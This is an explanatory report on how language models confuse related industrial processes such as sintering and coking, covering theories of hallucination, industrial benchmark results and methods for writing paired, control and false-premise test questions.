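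Huang and colleagues propose that training works on whatever contributes most to the total error. At first, common facts contribute most because there are more of them. Once the model has learned those, rarer facts account for more of the remaining error, and training begins to correct them. Recovery took longer when the data were more varied. They suggest that the text used for commercial models is so large and varied that many rare facts never get corrected. They did not test this on a commercial model, but it would explain how a bigger model could learn more rare facts and still overshadow the rarest.

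A high score and a high R are compatible in any case. Accuracy averages over every question, and a model could improve on most of them while transfers became a larger share of its remaining mistakes. Hu and colleagues found something close to this. They also asked the models directly about the facts needed to tell each pair of scientists apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its low thinking setting, chose the wrong scientist in only 2.5 percent of cases, but in 78 percent of those it had answered both direct questions correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low setting, the error rate was 23.9 percent, and 61 percent of the errors involved facts it had given correctly elsewhere. (Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may flatter it.)

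So a model can fail to use a fact that it can state. More thinking often helps. It cut errors from 23.9 to 6.2 percent for Claude and from 37.2 to 10.6 percent for DeepSeek, but GPT-5.2 improved by only 1.5 points and Gemini got slightly worse. All four models now have successors. Size alone poorly predicts whether a current model will confuse two processes, and overall accuracy is not a much better predictor.

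### Facts that appear only once

Overshadowing can explain a false answer only if the right answer is somewhere in the training text. But some process-level facts, such as one plant's emission factor, may appear there once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues analyse such facts using the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn.

Their argument relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist records 100 animals and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to an unrecorded species is about 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the statements in a training set give facts that appear only once, about 20 percent of new questions from the same source will concern facts that are not in the training set. The model can only guess at these facts, and if the question is about someone's birthday, the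 guess will almost always be wrong.

For a model fresh from pre-training, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 percent probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, is the calibration error, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text. Pre-training tends to make δ small.

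Take 100 million statements about birthdays, 20 percent of them facts that appear once. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so:

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A well-calibrated model would therefore give a wrong birthday at least 18 percent of the time. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a similar bound for a setting without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large.

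The guarantee does not extend to a narrow subject on its own. With 10,000 statements instead of 100 million, the third term grows to 0.90 and the bound drops below zero, so it rules nothing out. Process-level facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. A model might work out roughly how hot a sinter bed gets from the melting behaviour of its ingredients, but it could hardly work out the emission factor that one laboratory measured. The argument therefore applies best to emission figures and less well to feeds and temperatures.

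### Why models guess instead of declining

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it has no reliable answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right would average 0.3 points per question by guessing and zero by declining, so it scores higher by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

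They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75 percent the deduction is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the deduction for a threshold of two-thirds.) The same guess is now worth:

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points

Declining is clearly better. This shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of any model's guessing the scoring causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under the two schemes, and Kalai and colleagues report no such experiment.

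The wording of a question can also make a model more likely to guess. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They counted an answer as a hallucination unless the model declined to answer or denied that the thing existed. Across six small open models, the average hallucination rate was 16.2 percent for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4 percent for questions about what it meant.

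A question about meaning assumes that there is something to explain. "Why does sintering emit this compound?" makes the same assumption, but it may have no good answer if the compound is only a trace or comes from somewhere else. This assumption is probably the best available explanation for why a model invents a cause. The answer would be incomplete without one, and the model can easily supply one from a related process. The PVC explanation that Su and colleagues attribute to GLM-4 would fit, except that their question did not ask for a cause. Jung and Gonen asked why some made-up terms had their names, but none of these studies tested a model on why something happens in a physical process.

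### Familiar names with missing facts

Researchers have also looked inside models for what determines whether they answer or decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler signals. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could recall facts about them, then found one signal that responded to familiar names such as "Michael Jordan" and another that responded to unfamiliar ones such as "Michael Joordan".

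Strengthening the "unfamiliar" signal made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "familiar" signal made the model slightly less likely to refuse questions about obscure names, and in one case it invented facts about a player who did not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Signals that lead to "I can't answer" appear to be on by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays, the model declined to answer. When they strengthened the familiar-name signals, it named a sport seemingly at random.

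The paper's most relevant example for industrial questions is a request for a fact the model lacks about a familiar name. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he had not written. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Signals for a known name were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline that request as well.

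"Sintering" is a familiar word in the same way. A guess, by analogy with people's names, is that it could suppress a refusal even when the model has no reliable emission factor to offer. A sinter plant would then be a riskier subject than a process with an obscure name. Lindsey and colleagues chose examples that their method could explain, which it does for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they needed unusually strong interventions to change the answers. Not every model declines by default, either. In Jung and Gonen's test, Gemma 3 12B answered 73.3 percent of questions about made-up things, while Llama 3.1 8B answered only 7.3 percent.

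### Generic summaries

It is well established that models leave out facts that a full answer needs, as the photograph test in GAMUT showed, but the reason is much less clear. The argument about guessing predicts the opposite, because a test that gives credit only for a correct specific answer should encourage "September 30" over "sometime in autumn". That argument cannot by itself explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed six chemical families without saying which mattered.

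Post-training may have the opposite effect, because a developer who penalises false statements might teach a model to stay vague. Kalai and colleagues mention leaving out details as one way for a model to signal uncertainty. They also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. This trade-off concerns everything a model could write, so applying it to the detail in one answer is conjecture.

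Overshadowing also suggests that the answer may reflect what the whole family of processes has in common, if the word "sintering" has little influence and no single related process dominates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list would fit this explanation. But in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the shared words led to one specific wrong answer, such as Dubai, not a vague one.

For Su and colleagues' comparison, the dullest explanation may be the right one: a broad question got broad answers.

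### Predictions that a test could check

If overshadowing causes the transfers, they should run mostly in one direction. A model trained on more text about coking should give coking answers to sintering questions more often than the reverse. Equally frequent errors in both directions would suggest that the model cannot distinguish the two processes. The evaluator should write down which process is expected to dominate before running the test, or use a model like OLMo and count how often its training text states the fact.

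The amount of shared wording should matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that R also rises with the logarithm of relative length, which is the combined length of the shared and distinguishing words divided by the length of the distinguishing words. When a short question described a cat as dead, GPT-4o gave a zero chance of finding it alive, but it answered 50 percent when a longer version still described the cat as dead and added the details of Schrödinger's box. Placing a question about sintering in a long description of a steelworks should therefore increase transfers, and replacing "sintering" with "iron-ore sintering on a moving grate" should reduce them.

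Hu and colleagues' theory adds an exception for subjects that training text often discusses together, because a model may learn what separates them. Textbooks on ironmaking routinely cover coking and ore sintering together, so models might confuse those two less than they confuse ore sintering with powder sintering. Paired questions covering both cases could test this.

Repeating a question should help to separate transfers from guesses. A guess at an unknown figure should vary between runs, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, while a transfer should stay the same. Hu and colleagues found that checking a model's answers for disagreement detected its mistakes about scientists barely better than chance, because the wrong answers were often confident. Stating a penalty for errors should also help, since it should turn guesses into "I don't know" but leave most transfers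 unchanged.

The evaluator can check whether the model has the fact by asking for it directly in a separate conversation. The model may give the correct answer there, that sintering draws air through the bed, but describe a sealed oven when comparing the two plants. In that case, it has failed to use a fact it can give when asked. Under the familiar-name account, a model asked for a figure that almost nobody has published should give wrong answers more often about sintering and refuse more often about an obscure process.

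When a model gives a generic summary, the easiest test is to ask again for the missing detail. If it then gives the correct figure, it was able to supply the detail but had left it out. A wrong figure suggests that the first answer was vague because the model lacked the detail, and the follow-up question has led it to make a false statement where it had previously only omitted something.

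## What industrial benchmarks show about current models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. An evaluator who can use an existing one avoids most of the work of building a test. Several now cover industrial subjects, and they are good enough to rule out weak models and to identify which kinds of question models struggle with. But none of those described below scores how often a model attributes the properties of one process to another.

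*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the industrial benchmarks, tested 18 models on 43,282 questions from seven sectors: aerospace, electric power, metallurgy, rail transit, cars, petroleum and chemicals.

### Where the questions came from

Wang, Li and colleagues collected research papers, industry standards and textbooks, and had a language model pick out the main facts. They then had Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model write four questions from each of 12,151 source texts, one at each of four levels.

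| Level | What a question asks for | Format | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A term, value or category | One right option out of four | Right or wrong |
| Comprehension | A principle, formula or sequence of steps | One right option out of four | Right or wrong |
| Reasoning | A comparison, or the factors that affect a result | Two or more right options out of four | Only for the exact set |
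| Engineering application | A root cause, a fault or a consequence | Open question | 1 to 10, from a model judge |

Qwen-Plus wrote 48,604 questions. Automatic checks removed 3,100 of them, and human reviewers removed 2,222 and revised and kept another 7,266. In total, about a quarter of the questions needed to be removed or revised.

The reviewers removed 745 questions that nobody could answer without the source document, such as one about the measured efficiency of a particular prototype transformer, but some questions of this kind remained. One sample question in the paper asks which criterion sets the number of clusters in "the described radar emitter classification framework", but doesn't describe the framework. Another asks which threats to mine safety a "TOPSIS analysis" identified. TOPSIS is a general method for ranking options, so the answer depends on which analysis is meant. An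 experienced mining engineer might have got that question wrong, as 14 of the 18 models did.

Qwen-Plus wrote questions for the benchmark and was also one of the 18 models tested, which could have given it an advantage. Wang, Li and colleagues checked this by having Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 new questions from 100 of the source texts. The ranking of 12 models stayed similar (a correlation of 0.79), and the Qwen models did slightly worse on the questions from Qwen-Plus than on those from Claude.

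Only the aerospace questions come in both English and Chinese. GPT-5 scored 0.824 out of 1 in English and 0.755 in Chinese. The metallurgy results, which matter most for steelmaking, come only from questions in Chinese, so they may not apply when an evaluator asks in English.

### Scores by model and sector

The overall score combines accuracy on the multiple-choice questions with the judge's marks for the open answers. It ranged from 0.395 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, to 0.829 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

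| Model | Overall | Electric power | Metallurgy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.829 | 0.876 | 0.783 |
| GPT-5 | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.749 | 0.818 | 0.686 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.729 | 0.820 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.463 | 0.557 | 0.369 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.669 | 0.759 | 0.595 |

Most of the 18 models are old. Only GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro date from 2026, and the list doesn't include Gemini 4 or any Claude model. Newer models aren't always better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came slightly below GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

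The models also ran with thinking switched off or at its lowest setting, which is not how most people would use them for a technical question. When Wang, Li and colleagues raised the thinking setting for 11 models, scores on the Chinese questions rose by an average of only 2.8 points out of 100 at the reasoning level and 0.6 points on the open questions. GPT-6 Sol was not among the 11. Thinking helped some models far more in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, probably because those models already had the facts they needed.

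Every model scored highest in electric power and lowest in metallurgy, partly because the mix of questions differs between sectors. "Data extraction" questions, which ask for a specific number from the source, are the hardest kind at the memory level. They make up 43 percent of the memory questions in metallurgy but only 8 percent in electric power. When Wang, Li and colleagues reweighted the sectors to the same mix, the gap between metallurgy's multiple-choice accuracy and the average of the other sectors fell from 9.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

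The remaining 5.4 points are more worrying for anyone asking about a steelworks. Models extracted data about as well in metallurgy as in the other sectors (48.5 percent against 48.7). The gap was largest on questions about concepts and processes. Models correctly answered 61.5 percent of metallurgy questions that asked them to describe a process, compared with 71.3 percent in other sectors. On questions about which factors affect a result, they scored 38.6 percent in metallurgy and 48.9 percent elsewhere.

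"Metallurgy" is a broad label, though. One of the paper's examples for the sector concerns the infrared spectrum of an oil. Wang, Li and colleagues report no scores for individual processes such as sintering, but each question includes a reference to its source document, so an evaluator could pick out the questions about a given process.

### Specific values and surplus options

GPT-6 Sol got 26 percent of data-extraction questions wrong, compared with 4 to 7 percent for other kinds of memory question. GPT-5 got 43 percent wrong. These figures understate how many values the models lacked, because a model that picks at random from four options will be right a quarter of the time. If GPT-6 Sol guessed at random whenever it lacked the value, then:

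share of values it lacked = 0.26 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.35

The share would be even higher if it could sometimes rule out an implausible option. Many of these values probably appear in only one paper each, and Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get such facts wrong. Some are also unfair tests of industrial knowledge, for the same reason as the TOPSIS question.

On reasoning-level questions, which have several right options, models in several families most often erred by choosing all the right options and adding wrong ones. This accounted for 69.5 percent of errors by the GPT models, 61.8 percent for GLM and 54.0 percent for Qwen. DeepSeek's two models most often left out right options, which accounted for 51.1 percent of their errors.

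Exact-set scoring hides this difference. Suppose that the right options are A, B and D, and a model chooses all four. Its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/3, which gives an F1 score (a standard way of combining the two) of:

2 × 0.75 × 1 ÷ (0.75 + 1) ≈ 0.86

Exact-set scoring gives zero to an answer with a surplus option, even if the other options are right. When Wang, Li and colleagues scored the same responses both ways, the average over all 18 models was 0.507 for exact sets and 0.853 for F1. A typical wrong answer contained most of the right options and a surplus one, so an evaluator who saw only the lower figure might wrongly conclude that models know only half of what they need. A surplus option might mean an unnecessary measurement in a list of pollutants to monitor, but it could be dangerous in a list of safe cleaning agents.

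### Answering without options

An engineer who asks a chat model about a furnace doesn't give it four answers to choose from. To see how much the question format matters, Wang, Li and colleagues drew two random samples from the benchmark, each with 350 questions per level. They put every question in one sample into single-choice form and every question in the other into open form. Experts reviewed each conversion.

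The open questions were scored under two rules. One gave partial credit on the 1-to-10 scale. The other counted an answer as correct only if it covered every key point in the reference answer and contradicted none of them. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Format and scoring | Memory | Comprehension | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right option out of four | 74.0 | 80.5 | 69.5 |
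| Open, partial credit, Qwen-Plus as judge | 48.2 | 56.1 | 52.2 |
| Open, every key point, Qwen-Plus as judge | 21.9 | 14.0 | 5.9 |
| Open, every key point, GPT-6 Sol as judge | 35.6 | 28.7 | 14.1 |

The two samples contain different questions, and Wang, Li and colleagues ran 12 models on one and 10 on the other. The size of the drop is therefore approximate, but it is far too large for these differences to explain.

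Lucky guesses explain only a little of it. If models guessed at random whenever they didn't know, a score of 74.0 percent would mean that they knew about 65 percent of the memory answers, well above the 22 to 36 percent they could produce unaided. Recognising the right answer among four is evidently much easier than recalling it. The strict rule also costs a model credit for a sound answer that happens to differ from the reference, and the 14-point disagreement between judges on memory questions suggests that this isn't rare. (How well judges agree is a subject in itself.)

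Scores under the strict rule fall steeply from memory to reasoning because the reference answers get longer at each level and therefore contain more key points to miss.

Partial credit can be generous on the open questions from the engineering level. Of 195 Qwen-Plus answers that scored at least 8 out of 10, 132 failed the strict rule. When the same kind of question came with options, GPT-5 got 98.9 percent right and Qwen-Plus 97.4 percent, probably because the wrong options, which Claude had written, were too easy to reject. A high multiple-choice score on root causes is therefore poor evidence that a model can diagnose a fault when asked an open question.

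### Errors about processes and causes

IndustrialKnowEval doesn't count how many answers invent a cause, although 6,421 of its 10,488 open questions are root-cause questions, which should make it a good place to look for invented causes. Its scoring instructions cap an answer with a factual error at 5 points, but an answer can also score 5 because of omissions, so a score of 5 doesn't show that the answer contained an error.

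The paper prints a few wrong answers in full or in part, all from GPT-5. The one about a root cause scored 2 out of 10. The question was why a peak labelled "νc=0" might grow stronger in an oil's infrared spectrum. The reference answer is that the oil contains more carbonyl groups (carbon double-bonded to oxygen), for instance because it has oxidised. GPT-5 attributed the change to stray light, a saturated detector and other instrument faults near zero frequency.

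GPT-5 invented a cause for a signal at zero because a misprint made the question appear to be about one. Chemists write the carbonyl group as C=O, with the letter O, but the printed question has a zero. A good chemist would probably have spotted the misprint, so it doesn't fully excuse the answer, but an evaluator who counted this as a failure of industrial knowledge would be partly measuring the effect of a typing error.

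The error closest to a cross-process transfer came on a question about permanent magnets. Manufacturers can improve a magnet by letting a molten alloy seep along the boundaries between its grains, and the question asked for the main role of praseodymium in one such alloy. According to the answer key, praseodymium helps the liquid wet the boundaries. GPT-5 chose "substitute for Nd" (neodymium), which Wang, Li and colleagues describe as a common role of rare-earth elements in these magnets but not the mechanism in this alloy. Four of the 18 models got the question wrong.

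Another question was about the best pH for treating acidic wastewater with a chemical made from red mud, a residue of aluminium production. The answer key gives pH 8, but GPT-5 chose pH 4. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the model relied on general knowledge about acidic wastewater.

Both diagnoses are plausible, but no direct evidence supports either. The prompt limited replies to the letter of an option, so GPT-5 gave no explanation to examine, and a random guess would have looked the same.

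At least 12 of the 18 models chose the same wrong answer on 6.8 percent of the multiple-choice questions, or roughly 2,200. Some of these answers may be transfers that many models share, and others may reflect mistakes in the answer key. Reading a sample of the questions would be an easy way to find out.

Wang, Li and colleagues also asked four models each reasoning question five times, at a higher temperature. GPT-5's five answers were all right or all wrong on 88.6 percent of questions, so asking again seldom corrected a wrong answer. The paper doesn't report whether the five wrong answers were identical, which would help distinguish a transfer from a guess.

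An older study of root causes, *Can Foundational Large Language Models Assist with Conducting Pharmaceuticals Manufacturing Investigations?* (Salami, Smith-Goettler and Yadav, 2024), used a much easier task. It gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 the full text of 20 reports on production problems at a drug company. The models only had to extract five details from each report, including the root cause that the investigators had already identified.

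Salami and colleagues describe no case in which a model invented a root cause, but in several cases GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave a contributing factor as the main cause. The researchers marked these answers "acceptable" because better prompts could mostly fix them. This credits the models with answers they had not given, and a stricter scorer would have counted the original answers as errors.

The clearest hallucination involved a report that didn't name the manufacturing site but mentioned the drug company and an outside contractor in a particular state. Claude 2 named the company's own site in that state. When asked to explain, it gave reasoning that linked the company, the contractor and the state. A model could easily invent a cause in the same way, by drawing a wrong inference from true details, although this study doesn't show an example.

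### Tests of a single industry

Narrower benchmarks avoid the problem of broad sector labels. The one with the most detailed published scores covers aircraft manufacturing. In *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a Gemini model to write questions from textbooks and guidelines, and experts reviewed about 300 of them. Each question had six options, any number of which could be correct. The results cover 2,480 questions on assembly, materials and structural steel.

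The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose exactly the right set of options for 50.75 percent of questions, and GPT-4o did so for 44.00 percent. Random choice would succeed less than 2 percent of the time, because six options allow 63 sets. All the models are long out of date, so the test's scoring method is now more useful than its results.

Liu, Cui and colleagues gave 1 point for each right option a model chose and deducted 3 for each wrong one. If a model thinks an option has probability p of being right, choosing it is worth:

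p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is above 75 percent, so the rule matches the 3-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for a 75 percent threshold. On questions about materials, three of the 11 models had negative average scores because they lost more points through wrong choices than they gained through right ones. Accuracy alone would not have shown this. But the paper doesn't mention telling the models about the penalty, and without that information they couldn't have become more cautious in response to it.

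The paper's count of "attempted" questions mostly reflects whether the scoring software could read the answer, so it doesn't measure abstention. For a thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the software recorded only 717 answers out of 2,480 because the model also wrote out its reasoning. In two of the three subject areas, that model's reported accuracy is the number of recorded answers divided by the number of questions, so its scores are best ignored.

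*Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes FDM-Bench, a benchmark for fused deposition modelling, in which a 3D printer builds a part from melted filament. Models have to find faults in the printer's instructions and answer questions from users with different levels of expertise. The original test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models, according to *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025), so its results are weak evidence about current models.

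A newer set may be more useful for studying transfers, because it covers several related processes. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) presents 127 questions, in short-answer and multiple-choice form, on methods that include laser powder bed fusion and binder jetting. Both methods start with a bed of powder, but laser powder bed fusion melts it with a laser, while binder jetting holds it together with a liquid glue. A model that confused them would make much the same kind of mistake as one that confused coking with sintering.

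*FailureSensorIQ* (2025) covers links between sensors and faults across various types of industrial equipment, using data from international standards. *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) describes the 2,667 single-answer questions in FailureSensorIQ. In some, the model is given a machine and a fault and must pick the sensor that would detect it. In others, it is given the machine and the sensor and must pick the fault. An evaluator could look for questions where the same fault calls for different sensors on two machines, and use them as a pair.

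FailureSensorIQ also includes altered versions of its questions that keep the same right answer. One version changes the letters of the options, and a harder version also changes the wording. If a model's answer changes when only the letters do, the model was not relying on knowledge of the machine. This check is easy to add to any multiple-choice test.

### Wrong answers and refusals

IndustrialKnowEval's multiple-choice prompts demand an option letter, so a model that doesn't know has to guess. The best current figures on whether models guess or decline come from the factual-recall test AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed to penalise wrong answers but not refusals. It uses two measures besides accuracy:

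- net score = percentage of answers that are correct − percentage that are incorrect
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly, including refusals and partly correct answers

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, launched in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent.

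The published figures allow a closer comparison of Carbon with Fable 5.1, whose accuracy of 68 percent and net score of 46 mean that it was wrong on about 22 percent of questions. For Carbon, with accuracy a:

a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54, so a ≈ 0.59

Carbon answered about 59 percent of questions correctly and about 5 percent wrongly, and it declined or only partly answered the rest. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. An engineer who can look up whatever the model leaves unanswered would be better off with Carbon.

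Models have improved quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

None of these figures covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Neon, which held the top three places on the general index in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). These models may not behave like their predecessors. On the original question set, Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 percent against 65.4), but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent because it declined fewer questions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

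An evaluator can test a newer model on the questions that Artificial Analysis has made public. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Developers' own figures need more care. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and later the same day gave 2 percent. The rate given for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. A hallucination rate also means little without its denominator. Carbon answered 5 percent of all questions wrongly, which is 11 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

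Anthropic's safety system may pass a flagged message, such as a chemistry question, from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8 percent of tasks, mostly scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Anyone testing a Claude model on toxic emissions should record which model produced each answer.

AA-Omniscience has no separate industrial score. One of its six broad subjects combines science, engineering and mathematics, so a model may decline to answer questions in that subject more or less readily than questions about a steelworks.

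### Where a wrong answer came from

Two models with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Suppose that 100 questions about sintering each have four options: the right answer, the answer for coking and two unrelated errors. Both models get 20 wrong. One chooses the coking answer in 18 of those cases, while the other chooses each wrong option six or seven times. Both have the same accuracy, 80 percent, and the same net score, but only the first has a clear tendency to confuse the two processes.

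IndustrialKnowEval doesn't label which wrong options describe a related process. Some may well do so, because Qwen-Plus was instructed to base wrong options on typical misconceptions or near-correct variants. The four questions from each source text also test different facts, and none is paired with the same question about another process. An evaluator could select the questions on sintering and label the wrong options by hand, though writing a small set of paired questions might take less time.

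## Writing the questions and the answer key

A test for cross-process transfer can be small, but every question needs a correct answer that an expert could defend. Most of the work is therefore establishing facts, which the evaluator does before writing any questions.

### Listing where the processes differ

The evaluator first lists the processes that a model might confuse with the target. For iron-ore sintering, these include the bonding of pressed metal powder, which is also called sintering; coking, which is often done at the same site; and pelletizing, which also prepares ore for the blast furnace. Electric-arc steelmaking has less in common with sintering, but it belongs on the list because Su and colleagues report that GLM-4 included a cause from that process in an answer about sintering.

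Hu and colleagues paired similar scientists by removing the names from Wikipedia-based profiles and comparing the remaining text with software. For only a handful of processes, an engineer can remove the names and compare the descriptions by hand. For example, "heats a solid feed to make porous lumps for the blast furnace" describes both coking and sintering, so a model could easily confuse them.

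The next step is a table of facts with one column per process.

| Fact | Iron-ore sintering | By-product coking | Electric-arc steelmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main solid feed | Iron-ore fines | Coal | Mostly steel scrap |
| Source of heat | Coke breeze burning inside the bed | Gas burning in flues behind the oven walls | Mainly an electric arc |
| Air in the material | Fans draw it through the bed | The oven keeps it out | Varies; many furnaces inject oxygen |
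| Role of coke | Fuel | Product | At most a minor addition |
| Operation | Continuous | In batches, for most of a day | In batches, often of about an hour |
| Next stop for the product | Blast furnace | Blast furnace | Refining and casting |

By-product coke ovens, the common design, collect the gas and tar from the coal. Heat-recovery ovens let in some air above the coal and burn the gas inside the oven. "Coke ovens keep air out" is therefore true only of by-product ovens, and a question about it should name that design. Finding such exceptions while filling in the table helps avoid marking a model's correct answer wrong.

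### Paired questions and controls

Each row in which two processes differ can supply a pair of questions that are identical except for the name of the process. For example, the evaluator might ask "What part does air play inside the material as it heats?" about iron-ore sintering and then, in a separate conversation, about by-product coking. If the model gives the same answer both times, it has not distinguished between the two processes.

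Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used the same idea to test language software in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small edits to items from ten existing tests, usually changing the right answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, which a model passes only if it gets every version right. On a reading test called DROP, the model's score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited questions, and it passed 39.0 percent of the sets.

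The models are long out of date, but one result shows why pairs are worth writing. Gardner and colleagues tested a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, such as whether "with forks" belongs to "ate" or to "spaghetti" in "We ate spaghetti with forks". The parser had scored 95.7 percent on a standard test but passed only 17.3 percent of the contrast sets, because it nearly always attached the phrase to the same word, whether the phrase was "with forks" or "with meatballs".

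On 20 pairs of questions about sintering and coking, a chat model that always gives the coking answer would get 20 of the 40 questions right, or 50 percent, but would pass none of the pairs because it would get one question wrong in each.

An edited question might be harder than the original. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered items that other members of the team had written. On four of the tests, they scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower after the edits, while the models scored 4.6 to 15.2 points lower. For most of the tests, each edited item took only one to three minutes to produce. Questions about industrial processes will take longer, because someone has to look up both answers.

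As a check, Hu and colleagues repeated their questions with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Six of the eight combinations of model and thinking setting then made no errors, and the worst got 3.4 percent of questions wrong. An evaluator can easily do the same by giving the model the table of facts along with the paired questions. If a capable model still gets a pair wrong, the questions are probably badly worded.

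The set also needs controls, which are questions with the same answer for both processes. Coke and sinter both go to the blast furnace, for example. If a model answers that sinter goes to a rolling mill, the answer is wrong, but the error doesn't come from coking. A model that fails many controls probably has little general knowledge of steelworks, so its errors on the pairs are weaker evidence of transfer.

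A model that passes every pair may still confuse the two processes, since the evaluator can only test some of the differences. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about contrast sets, which can reveal a weakness but can't show that a model has none.

### Questions about causes and false premises

A cause question is about why something happens in the target process. In a multiple-choice version, each wrong option should be a real cause from a related process. For example, the question could be "Why does a sinter bed go on burning after it has passed the ignition burners?" The correct answer is that the coke breeze in the mix burns in the air drawn through it. The wrong options could be hot flues in the walls (coking), an electric arc (arc steelmaking) and burners along the length of the machine (pelletizing). A wrong choice then also shows which process the error may have come from.

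The evaluator should ask the open version of the question first, in a separate conversation, because models can pick a right answer from a list far more easily than they can produce one. If the open answer is too vague to classify, the evaluator can then ask the version with options.

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. "Why must a sinter plant keep air out of the bed?" has a false premise, but the same question about a by-product coke oven is sensible. Any row of the table can supply both kinds of question. A good answer to the sintering question is that air passes through the bed and the fire needs it.

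The sensible version of each question is as important as the false one. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared ways of getting models to notice false premises, using questions about cancer, general facts and everyday matters. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false premises also "corrected" more true ones.

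They traced the problem to the step where a model checks each premise. On the cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash, working without documents, rejected 93 of 100 false premises but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. An evaluator who asked only false-premise questions would have rated it an excellent checker. The model did better on general facts, accepting 222 of 300 true premises and rejecting 277 of 300 false ones.

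Wang, Shwartz and Gonen score both kinds of question from 1 to 5. For a false premise, 5 means that the model clearly identified and explained the error. For a true premise, 5 means that it made no attempt to correct the user. They also labelled 100 real questions to chat models and found that about 13 percent had a false premise, which gives a weighted score:

expected score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises

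Suppose one model scores 2 on questions with false premises and 4.8 on those with true ones, while a second model, which challenges premises more often, scores 4.8 and 3. If 13 percent of questions have false premises, the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.2, so the first model would serve most users better. But the 13 percent comes from general chat, and an engineer new to a process may start from false premises more often. An evaluator can test equal numbers of both kinds of question and afterwards weight the scores by how often each kind is expected.

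### Questions that no source can answer

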